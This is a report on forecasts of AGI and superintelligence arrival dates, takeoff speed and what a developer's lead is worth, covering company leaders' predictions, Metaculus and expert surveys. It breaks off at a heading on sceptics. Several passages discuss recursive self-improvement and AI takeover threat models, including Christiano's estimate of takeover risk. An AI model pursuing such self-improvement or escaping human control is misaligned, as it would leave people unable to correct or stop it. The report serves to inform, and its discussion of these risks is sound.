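# When superintelligent AI might arrive, and what a lead between developers would be worth

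## What is being forecast, and what counts as a lead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all of them. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but they don't count as superintelligent because they are good at only one task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Several companies now say they aim to build superintelligence. Company leaders, researchers and forecasters give dates for its arrival ranging from 2027 to many decades away. They also disagree about what would follow if one developer reached it a few months before the next.

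AI's abilities in December 2026 are high and uneven. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Alpöge found the proof working with Anthropic's model Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps are valid (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). The evaluation group METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI help accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier, mainly because of that estimate, but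 they did not think AI could yet do AI research without people.

### The ladder of milestones

"AGI" has so many definitions that some forecasters have mostly stopped using the term. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, uses a sequence of narrower milestones instead. The tests in the right-hand column come from the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

| Milestone | In plain words | The test |
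|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than the AI | In a present-day AI company, with 5 percent of the company's computing power, the AI alone gets as much coding done as all the human coders working without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would choose it, on its own, over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI | With 1 percent of the computing power, it directs research as well as a staff on which everyone is as skilled as the top researcher; it must also pass the AC test |
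| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States, though not all at once |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks | Under the same conditions, it stands twice as far above the best human as the best human stands above the median professional |

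The limits on computing power matter because an AI that needed every chip the company owns to match its engineers would replace nobody. Unlike AC, SAR requires research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The ASI test is the least precise of the four because nobody has a scale for measuring twice the best human's margin at tasks such as diplomacy or running a company.

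Two people who agree on every fact can give different dates because they have different milestones in mind. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all thought SAR would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. On the same evidence, they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. A more cautious member of the group could truthfully answer "2027" to a question about automated research and "2028 or later" to a question about automated office work.

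Writers also use the same terms to mean different things. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) counts AI that fully automates AI research as superintelligence, though this is two rungs below superintelligence on the Project's ladder. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes a much more demanding usage, in which ASI surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. Some dates do not refer to an ability at all. Mowshowitz lists several other end points that people mean by "timelines", including the first effects in the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

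The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for unaided machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for machines able to take over every occupation. A machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do their jobs, so much of the 69-year gap must come from how the questions were phrased.

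To judge how far up the ladder AI has come, forecasters use a handful of measures:

- A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes at a given success rate. It is fairly easy to measure and hard to connect to the ladder. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wondered whether AC needs an 80 percent horizon of one month or of a hundred years.
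- *Effective compute* is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. A developer that doubles its computation and also halves the computation needed for a given result has quadrupled its effective compute.
- The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), made by the research group Epoch AI, merges many benchmark results into one score. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, set the frontier at 161 points, rising by 15 points a year.
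- *Uplift* is the factor by which AI help speeds up human workers. It needs a label, because uplift in coding is usually larger than uplift across all research labour. In the August update Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2 and guessed that AC would correspond to about 20. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had put uplift across all AI research labour at 1.7.

Neither kind of uplift equals the speed-up in AI progress. Programmers who work four times as fast still have to wait for experiments to finish, and somebody still has to decide which experiments get the chips. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic is for overall progress, so it is a much stronger finding than a twofold uplift in labour would be.

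### What a date means

A forecast needs a probability as well as a date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* pointed out that some of Anthropic's statements sounded like a probability above 50 percent, but that the company had not made clear what number it meant.

A full forecast spreads probability over many years. The median is one point on that spread, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave AC a 10 percent chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50 percent by mid-2032 and 90 percent by 2085. So 40 percent of the probability fell in the five years before the median, and another 40 percent was spread over more than fifty years after it. Lifland has since moved the median earlier by years, but the lopsided shape is typical, because good surprises can bring a milestone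 no closer than today, while a bad one, such as a shortage of training data or a missing ability that nobody knows how to supply, can delay it for decades.

When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, the most likely single year (the mode) comes before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028, 12 percent to 2029 and 10 percent to 2030, and spreads the remaining 43 percent thinly over the rest of the century. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 is only 47 percent, so the median falls in 2030.

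This has caused confusion. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set the scenario in *AI 2027* around their most likely year (the mode), but their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. When the group published new forecasts some months later, several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median and reported the difference as a delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected them. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, so measuring from the mode overstated the change by about a year.

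Forecasts also differ in what they assume about human choices. The AI Futures Project calls a forecast "all things considered" when the forecaster has adjusted a model's output for whatever the model leaves out. Until August 2026, its forecasters had not settled whether to adjust for government intervention, and some assumed there would be none. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead then announced that all their forecasts would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible.

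The assumption that nobody slows down can matter as much as the evidence. If a forecaster sees a 60 percent chance of some milestone by the end of 2028 without a slowdown, and a 30 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to rule that date out, the overall chance of the milestone by then is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. That moves the median past 2028. The assumption also explains how Lifland and colleagues could forecast SAR for 2027 and, in the same article, urge a pause that would make the forecast wrong.

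### Recursive self-improvement and takeoff

Many of the short forecasts rest on an argument from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could do the same again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make. People who quote that line often omit his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, though Gizmodo includes it.

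Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. The date was wrong, but that does not refute the argument. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow is harder to defend. A machine that can design a better one starts a chain, but the chain speeds up only if each machine's extra ability outweighs the extra difficulty of the next improvement. If every step needs ten times the work of the last and each new machine works only twice as fast, each step takes five times as long as the one before. Good also required more of the machine than the argument needs, because a SAR is good enough at AI research to start the loop, whatever it can or cannot do elsewhere.

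The loop is now called recursive self-improvement. AI does some or all of the work of building better AI, which then does that work better. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses the term broadly, whether humans do nearly all the work or none of it, and whether the gains fizzle out or explode. In that sense it has already begun. Mowshowitz grants that it has no single starting moment, but still finds it useful to talk about a point when people are less and less involved and each advance speeds up the next.

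Takeoff is the period from AI that automates AI research to superintelligence, and takeoff speed refers to how long that period lasts. People use different milestones to measure it. The AI Futures Project often counts from AC to ASI. The economist Li Gan counts from AC to TED-AI, which gives a shorter takeoff even if both expect the same progress.

### Three measures of a lead

In a fast takeoff, a lead of a few months would mean a larger gap in ability between the leader and its rival. Ord lists this among the dangers of recursive self-improvement. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) distinguishes three quantities that help explain this. The *capability gap* is how much more capable the leader's AI is than the follower's at one moment. The *calendar lag* is how long ago the leader's AI was as capable as the follower's is now. The *catch-up time* is how long the follower would need to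 reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped.

In Gan's illustrative model, AI takes 18 months to go from AC to TED-AI and covers half of that distance in the last three months. A follower three months behind would therefore still have half the distance to cover when the leader reaches TED-AI. By Gan's equations, the same lag three months into the takeoff would put the follower only about 4 percent of the distance behind.

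Another reason catch-up time differs from the lag is *diffusion*, the part of a follower's progress that comes from the leader's work through publication, hiring, imitation or theft. Suppose a leader is 30 points ahead on some scale of ability, and both developers gain 5 points a month. The capability gap is 30 points and the calendar lag is six months. If the leader then stopped, and the follower had been making all 5 points by its own research, the follower would draw level in six months.

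Suppose instead that only 1 of the 5 points came from its own research and 4 came from diffusion, and that diffusion shrinks in proportion to the gap, since there is less and less left to copy. The follower still gains 5 points in the first weeks' monthly pace, but only 3 a month once the gap is down to 15, and barely more than 1 a month near the end. Gan's formula for the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

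where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month (here 4/30, or about 13 percent) and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops (here 4). The answer is about 12 months, twice the calendar lag.

Gan's own calibration also has a follower six months behind taking 12 months to catch up. Both figures are judgments borrowed from the AI Futures Project. The model implies that diffusion accounts for roughly four fifths of the follower's early progress, but nobody has measured that share. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, because more chips and better AI would let it make the same progress faster than the leader did. The size of a six-month lead therefore doesn't determine how long the leader could stop before being caught.

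In 2014 Bostrom introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* to describe power, which none of these quantities measures. It means technological and other advantages great enough to let their holder achieve complete domination of the world, whether or not the holder uses them. Amadori and colleagues describe one school of thought that expects the first developer of superintelligence would gain such an advantage, and another that expects AI will bring no military technology that lets one actor prevail over all the rest.

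A decisive strategic advantage is hard to achieve, and how much it takes depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination can also require far more than the power to destroy. A state that could wipe out its rivals only by destroying itself does not have a decisive strategic advantage.

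## What company leaders predict, and how their past predictions fared

Four of the six company leaders in this table expect AGI or something beyond it within about five years. The other two expect superintelligence but give no year.

| Speaker | Date said | What was predicted | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | August 2026 | An internal system that he would call AGI | End of 2026 |
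| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | July 2026 | AI that exceeds the sum of human intelligence | About 2031 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | "Powerful AI", able to do most or all jobs | "Much less than 5 years" |
| Alexandr Wang, Meta | November 2026 | Superintelligence | "Arriving", no year |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | July 2025 | Superintelligence | "In sight", no year |
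| OpenAI, as a company goal | October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |

### What the leaders said in 2026

Altman has given the nearest date. *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026) reported that he thought OpenAI was "not quite yet" at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, thought it was 80 percent of the way there. Eight days after the article came out, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had already reached AGI, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

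Three executives of one company could give three answers because they had no agreed test for AGI. Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term. In an interview with Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman accepted a more definite meaning, AI that outperforms people at most economically useful work, but warned against focusing too much on the wording. That definition is demanding, because a model that can prove theorems still falls short of it if it can't do an ordinary office job from start to finish.

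Altman also talks about the singularity, a supposed point after which AI improves too fast for people to follow or control. Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". In July 2026 he said on a podcast that humanity was now in the singularity, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In December he said on another podcast that humanity was only "on the eve of" it, according to Sanders (2026) in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. Taken literally, this contradicts what he had said less than five months earlier. He also said in December that he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029.

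Hassabis has been more consistent about what he means by AGI. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports that he defines it as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Hassabis also proposes an "Einstein Test", in which an AI that knew only the physics before Einstein would have to arrive at relativity by itself. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would not be enough to pass, because Riemann had already posed the problem, whereas Einstein had to work out that physics needed a new theory. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports that Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* AGI could appear by 2028 or perhaps 2029. It adds that DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome.

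Musk's milestone is much more advanced. He told *The Economist* that AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years (Ingham, 2026, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*). An AI could be better than every individual at every task and still fall short of eight billion people working together.

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he suspected that it would arrive in much less than five years and be technically able to do most or all jobs. He expected its effect on white-collar work to be spread over one to five years, so a slow change in employment would not by itself prove him wrong.

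Meta's two leaders have made predictions that would be hard to prove wrong by any particular date. Wang, the chief AI officer, wrote after the Riemann proof that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people's actions over the next year would matter greatly (The Express Tribune, *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming*, 2026). He also thought AI could soon do AI research on its own. Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was in sight and that the rest of the decade would probably be decisive.

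### OpenAI's goals for automated research

Altman announced two research goals for OpenAI in an October 2025 livestream, and they are easier to check than most of these statements because each has a specific job and month. He thought it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

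On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured the results and published the assessment itself.

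The objection has some force. According to one OpenAI figure, reported by Fortune (2026), its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. This measures how much the agents run, so a company could raise the number by giving them work that nobody needs. METR's estimate of a doubled pace of progress at Anthropic is closer to the evidence needed, though it concerns a different company.

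Still, the definition is modest, since a person chooses the task, specifies it well and supervises the work. OpenAI has probably met it. The 2028 goal is much harder, because Fortune describes a system that could set its own research questions. Even that system would not have to be a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), because it could choose worse questions than OpenAI's best staff.

### How earlier predictions turned out

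Musk has the longest record and the most misses. In July 2020 he told *The New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. That deadline passed in mid-2025, when AI was better than most people at many tasks but still unable to do most jobs. In March 2024 he posted on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year", and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. The prediction for 2025 failed on any ordinary reading. AI has since outdone every mathematician on at least one famous problem, but that happened a year late and in one field. At Davos in January 2026, Musk moved his date for AI smarter than any human to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest.

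Musk's March 2024 post also predicted that AI would be smarter than all of humanity combined in five years. That date hasn't arrived, but he has already pushed it back, because in July 2026 he still put the milestone about five years away. A forecast that stays the same distance ahead gives little information about when the event will happen.

Altman's record is better, particularly on specific abilities. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights. This clearly came true when an unreleased OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and the Riemann proof followed in November. In the same essay, he wrote that robots able to do real-world tasks "may" arrive in 2027, which is too loosely worded to score even when the year is over.

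*Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, by Quiroz-Gutierrez, reports that he also told the German newspaper *Die Welt* in September 2025 that within another couple of years AI might plausibly make scientific discoveries that people can't make on their own. Altman said that would start to feel like superintelligence. Within fourteen months, a mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years. A generous judge could count this as such a discovery, but a person contributed to it, and nobody can show that people would never have found a proof on their own. Even if it counts, the milestone is far below superintelligence on the AI Futures Project's ladder.

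Altman's remarks about AGI have fared worse. In a November 2024 interview, the investor Garry Tan asked Altman what he was excited about for 2025, and Altman answered "AGI". Many people took this as a forecast, though it may have been a quip or a statement of what he looked forward to working on. If it was a forecast, it failed, because even Brockman's contested claim came eight months after the end of 2025. In August 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", but a year later he predicted it by the end of 2026. That deadline is weeks away, but outsiders may have no way to check the prediction, because it concerns an internal system and what Altman himself would call it.

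It is too early to judge his best-known long-range forecast. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", though it might take longer. Two thousand days from then falls in March 2030, and four thousand in September 2035.

Amodei's forecasts are the most important ones whose outcomes are still unknown. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work by itself on tasks lasting days or weeks. He said it "could" come as early as 2026, which is a weak claim. In January 2025 he made a stronger one, that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely" to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He said building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.

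With about a year of that window left, AI meets some of the description, most obviously in mathematics. The nearest milestone on the ladder is TED-AI, and Lifland and colleagues give it a roughly even chance of arriving before 2028, so Amodei's forecast could easily turn out right or wrong. His newer phrase, "much less than 5 years", allows for 2029 as well as 2027, which makes the forecast looser but not clearly later.

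Unlike Musk, Hassabis has moved his predicted date earlier. In March 2025 he expected AGI to start emerging in five to ten years, so between 2030 and 2035. By June 2026 he expected it around 2030, plus or minus a year, according to InternetUA's *AGI може з’явитися до 2030 року* (2026), and by October he expected it in 2028 or 2029. None of these dates has arrived yet, but one would expect a forecaster to move his date earlier after a year in which AI did better than expected.

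Second-hand reports tend to make these predictions sound firmer, so anyone scoring them needs the original words. Altman called the research goals "plausible", but The Information, covering the same livestream, wrote that OpenAI "expects" to have such systems. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Amodei believes AI will beat humans at almost everything "by 2027", but links to an article with "shortly after 2027" in its headline. *Fortune* republished Quiroz-Gutierrez's article in June 2026, so Altman's remarks from September 2025 can look like a new forecast.

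### What the leaders know and what they stand to gain

Company leaders see models months before the public does. When Altman predicts what OpenAI will have by December, he presumably knows what it is training in August. This helps with forecasts a few months out, which fits the leaders' good record on near-term abilities. It helps much less with forecasts for 2031, because nobody has yet built the models that those forecasts depend on. Even near-term results can surprise insiders. Altman told Fortune that he hadn't expected the Navier–Stokes result so soon, although it came from his own company's model.

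They also benefit when people believe that AGI is near. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025), Altman said that OpenAI's pitch to top researchers who could earn more elsewhere was "just come build AGI". Predicting a near date can also attract investors. Musk made his latest forecast the month after SpaceX sold shares to the public, a sale that made him the world's first trillionaire. Near dates help with lobbying too. Amodei's "2026-2027" appeared in an essay urging the United States to tighten its controls on chip exports to China. Hassabis may have less need to impress investors, since Google pays for his laboratory, but he competes for the same researchers.

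A leader's motive to make a prediction doesn't make it false, but it does make hearing it less informative. For example, a leader might be 90 percent likely to say "AGI within three years" if it were true, and 70 percent likely to say it if it were false. Someone who started out at 40 percent should then move only to 46 percent after hearing it. If the leader were only 20 percent likely to say it when it was false, that person should move to 75 percent. Much of the disagreement about these leaders is about how likely they would be to make such predictions if they were false.

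The best reply to the charge that these predictions are only marketing is that several of the leaders also ask for limits that would cost them money. Altman doubts that "full RSI", meaning unrestricted recursive self-improvement, would go well for people, and wants limits on how fast and how far it goes. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman wants the laboratories to agree on such limits. Amodei has proposed letting the government block the deployment of unsafe models. Wang finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained self-improvement. A company interested only in sales would have little reason to tell governments that they might need to stop it.

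Company leaders give up fairly little by calling for limits, though, until someone adopts them. A limit that binds every laboratory also sets the leading one back less than stopping alone would, and may protect its position. The companies' actions are better evidence of what their leaders believe. OpenAI has paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from release in April 2026 and has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. These steps suggest that the companies' leaders do think their systems are becoming dangerous. Unlike the other speakers here, Musk told *The Economist* that even if there were a stop button, people probably shouldn't press it.

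None of this shows whether the dates are right. A company might pause because of what its current model can do to other people's computers, without knowing much about when superintelligence will arrive. The dates have some support from the AI Futures Project, which has no AI model to sell and whose forecasts are about as early, but researchers in most surveys have given later dates. Sincere people can also be bad at forecasting. Musk has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, a claim unlikely to help him sell AI, yet he has missed more of his own deadlines than anyone else in the table.

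## Surveys, forecasting panels and individual experts

Forecasters who don't run AI companies mostly give later dates than the people who do. The largest recent set of such forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys about once a month. Its experts are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The Institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly about geopolitics.

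### What the expert panel expects

The panel's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters also gave a median chance of 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

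The 2050 figure leaves out the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't come this century. Including that chance gives about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the chance doesn't reach 50 percent until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying median answers that may be from different people.

The Institute's definition of AGI is demanding. The system must be on sale, and in every mainly non-physical occupation it must beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This is roughly TED-AI with a price limit. A model that its developer kept internal wouldn't count, however capable it was, and neither would one that failed in a single profession. (A footnote in the same post describes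 the milestone as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, so it isn't entirely clear which standard the panelists had in mind.)

Forecasting how a panel will vote is also different from forecasting what will happen. On another question, the Institute asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would choose "rapid" as the description of AI progress, and reported the answers as though they were probabilities of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* pointed this out, and the Institute corrected its wording. An expert who gave rapid progress a 5 percent chance might expect a quarter of the panel to choose that label, because people will disagree about what they have seen. Similarly, a panelist who expects colleagues to be slow to admit that AGI exists should give a later year than the one in which AGI seems likely to arrive.

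The panel's forecasts of AI's impact don't fit these dates well. The Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on the writer Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Experts on average gave 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10. That is about a 35 percent chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, but they saw only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. Some of the difference may come from how the Institute summarized the answers, since a few very confident panelists can raise an average but barely move a median. Some experts may also think that AI could transform the world while still failing the AGI test in a few professions.

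The Institute had asked the same question about impact in summer 2025. Over the following nine months, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. These changes are small given how much AI improved in that period. Fifteen percent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11 percent lowered theirs by more than one.

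*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the spread in the panel's earlier forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. So about half of the spread would remain even if the experts all agreed on a central estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's next two waves turned to other subjects, with *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covering catastrophes and cybercrime and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covering possible benefits. The 2050 figure therefore predates METR's November report and the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, and the same experts might well give an earlier year now.

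### Metaculus

Metaculus is a forecasting website that anyone can join. Its users expect AGI about two decades earlier than the LEAP experts do, though they are forecasting something different. The site's "weakly general" AI is a single system with a range of skills that a typical college graduate has. For example, The Decoder explained in 2023 that it must be able to solve the mathematics part of the SAT from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The site's harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), also requires a robot that can assemble a model car, so slow progress in robotics could delay that date even if AI already outperformed every expert at desk work.

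A third question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, by the site user casens (2021), is about how long superintelligence would take to follow weakly general AI. The table gives the median for each question, with the 25th and 75th percentiles in brackets where known. The newer figures are from the second half of 2026, before METR's report.

| Metaculus question | 2025 | Second half of 2026 |
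|---|---|---|
| First weakly general AI | September 2027 (April 2026 to May 2031) | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) |
| First general AI | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |
| Months from weakly general AI to superintelligence | 32.6 | 28.1 (8.45 to 117) |

The last row covers more than takeoff, because a system could pass the weakly general test long before AI automates AI research. The range is also very wide, with a quarter of the probability on less than nine months and another quarter on almost ten years or more.

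The answers in the table aren't quite consistent. Counting 28 months from September 2027 gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median date for the first general AI. Medians of lopsided forecasts don't add exactly, and the combined median would probably be somewhat later than that. Even so, Metaculus users seem to expect superintelligence at about the same time as general AI, which is odd. A likely reason is that different people answered the questions. About 1,900 users forecast the arrival of general AI, and only 357 forecast the delay before superintelligence.

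### The 2023 survey and its two answers

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of AI researchers, with responses from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Their median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. For every occupation, it was 2116.

AI Impacts told respondents to both versions to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it, so slow adoption doesn't explain the 69-year gap. It also assigned people to the two versions at random, so different kinds of respondents don't explain the gap either. A plausible but unproven explanation is that "every occupation" makes people picture a surgeon or a carpenter and think of everything that could go wrong, while "every task" makes them think of the tests that AI keeps passing.

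The gap suggests that most respondents had no date in mind before they opened the survey and worked one out on the spot, starting from whatever the question brought to mind. A sample of 2,778 reduces the error that comes from asking only some researchers, but it doesn't reduce an error that the question's wording causes in everyone's answers. About 15 percent of the people invited took part, and those who found the subject interesting or alarming may have been more likely to reply.

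Changes between surveys are more informative than the dates themselves, provided that the wording stays the same. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that the median forecast for when AI could do every task had moved 13 years closer since the 2022 survey. That is a large revision for a single year, but it is much smaller than the effect of asking about occupations instead of tasks, so comparing dates from surveys with different wording is little help in judging whether opinion has changed.

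### What individual experts said in November 2026

Several experts published new forecasts in November 2026, mostly in response to METR's report on Anthropic and to the hundreds of new mathematical results AI produced that autumn.

Paul Christiano gave one of the most alarming forecasts. He heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent RLHF, the standard method for training AI on human ratings. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he said he was speaking as a private citizen. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down (transcript in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*). He meant AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling, which is well beyond AI that can only automate research.

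Christiano also put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. This estimate includes the possibility that developers slow down, but the one-third estimate doesn't, so dividing one by the other won't give his chance of takeover once superintelligence exists. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano, in a Toronto lecture, defined takeover as a situation in which AI systems are pursuing goals and making the decisions that matter, and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

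Christiano's main reason is recursive self-improvement. The mathematics results and METR's finding changed his view of how soon this could happen, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The argument is old, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, except for the timing.

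Patel changed his mind more than Christiano did. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible. He expects AI to match the best humans at AI research within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months.

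His argument starts from mathematics. In 2023 language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI succeeded because it is extremely persistent and can connect ideas from many neighbouring fields. He expects these strengths to matter even more in AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient and has little interest in theory for its own sake. His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier by combining existing ideas. If many more such combinations exist, a persistent AI could find them.

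The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. This is a good reply about mathematics, but the record there is weaker evidence about AI research than Patel suggests. A computer can check a proof with certainty and little computation, whereas a new training method may work in a small experiment and fail in a large one, and large experiments use a lot of expensive chips.

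In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel also responded to a reader who said he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what Patel forecasts. Patel largely agreed about present-day office work. He had spent a year and a half arguing that AI models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and he thinks it is "totally wrong" that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar jobs. His forecast therefore depends on automated research supplying what today's models lack.

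Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was more restrained. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 below 50 percent, "but not so far under". If nobody slowed down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028. He agreed with the move towards earlier dates but thought some people were overreacting by treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He also argued that METR's report should have been less surprising, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast they were moving.

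### The sceptics

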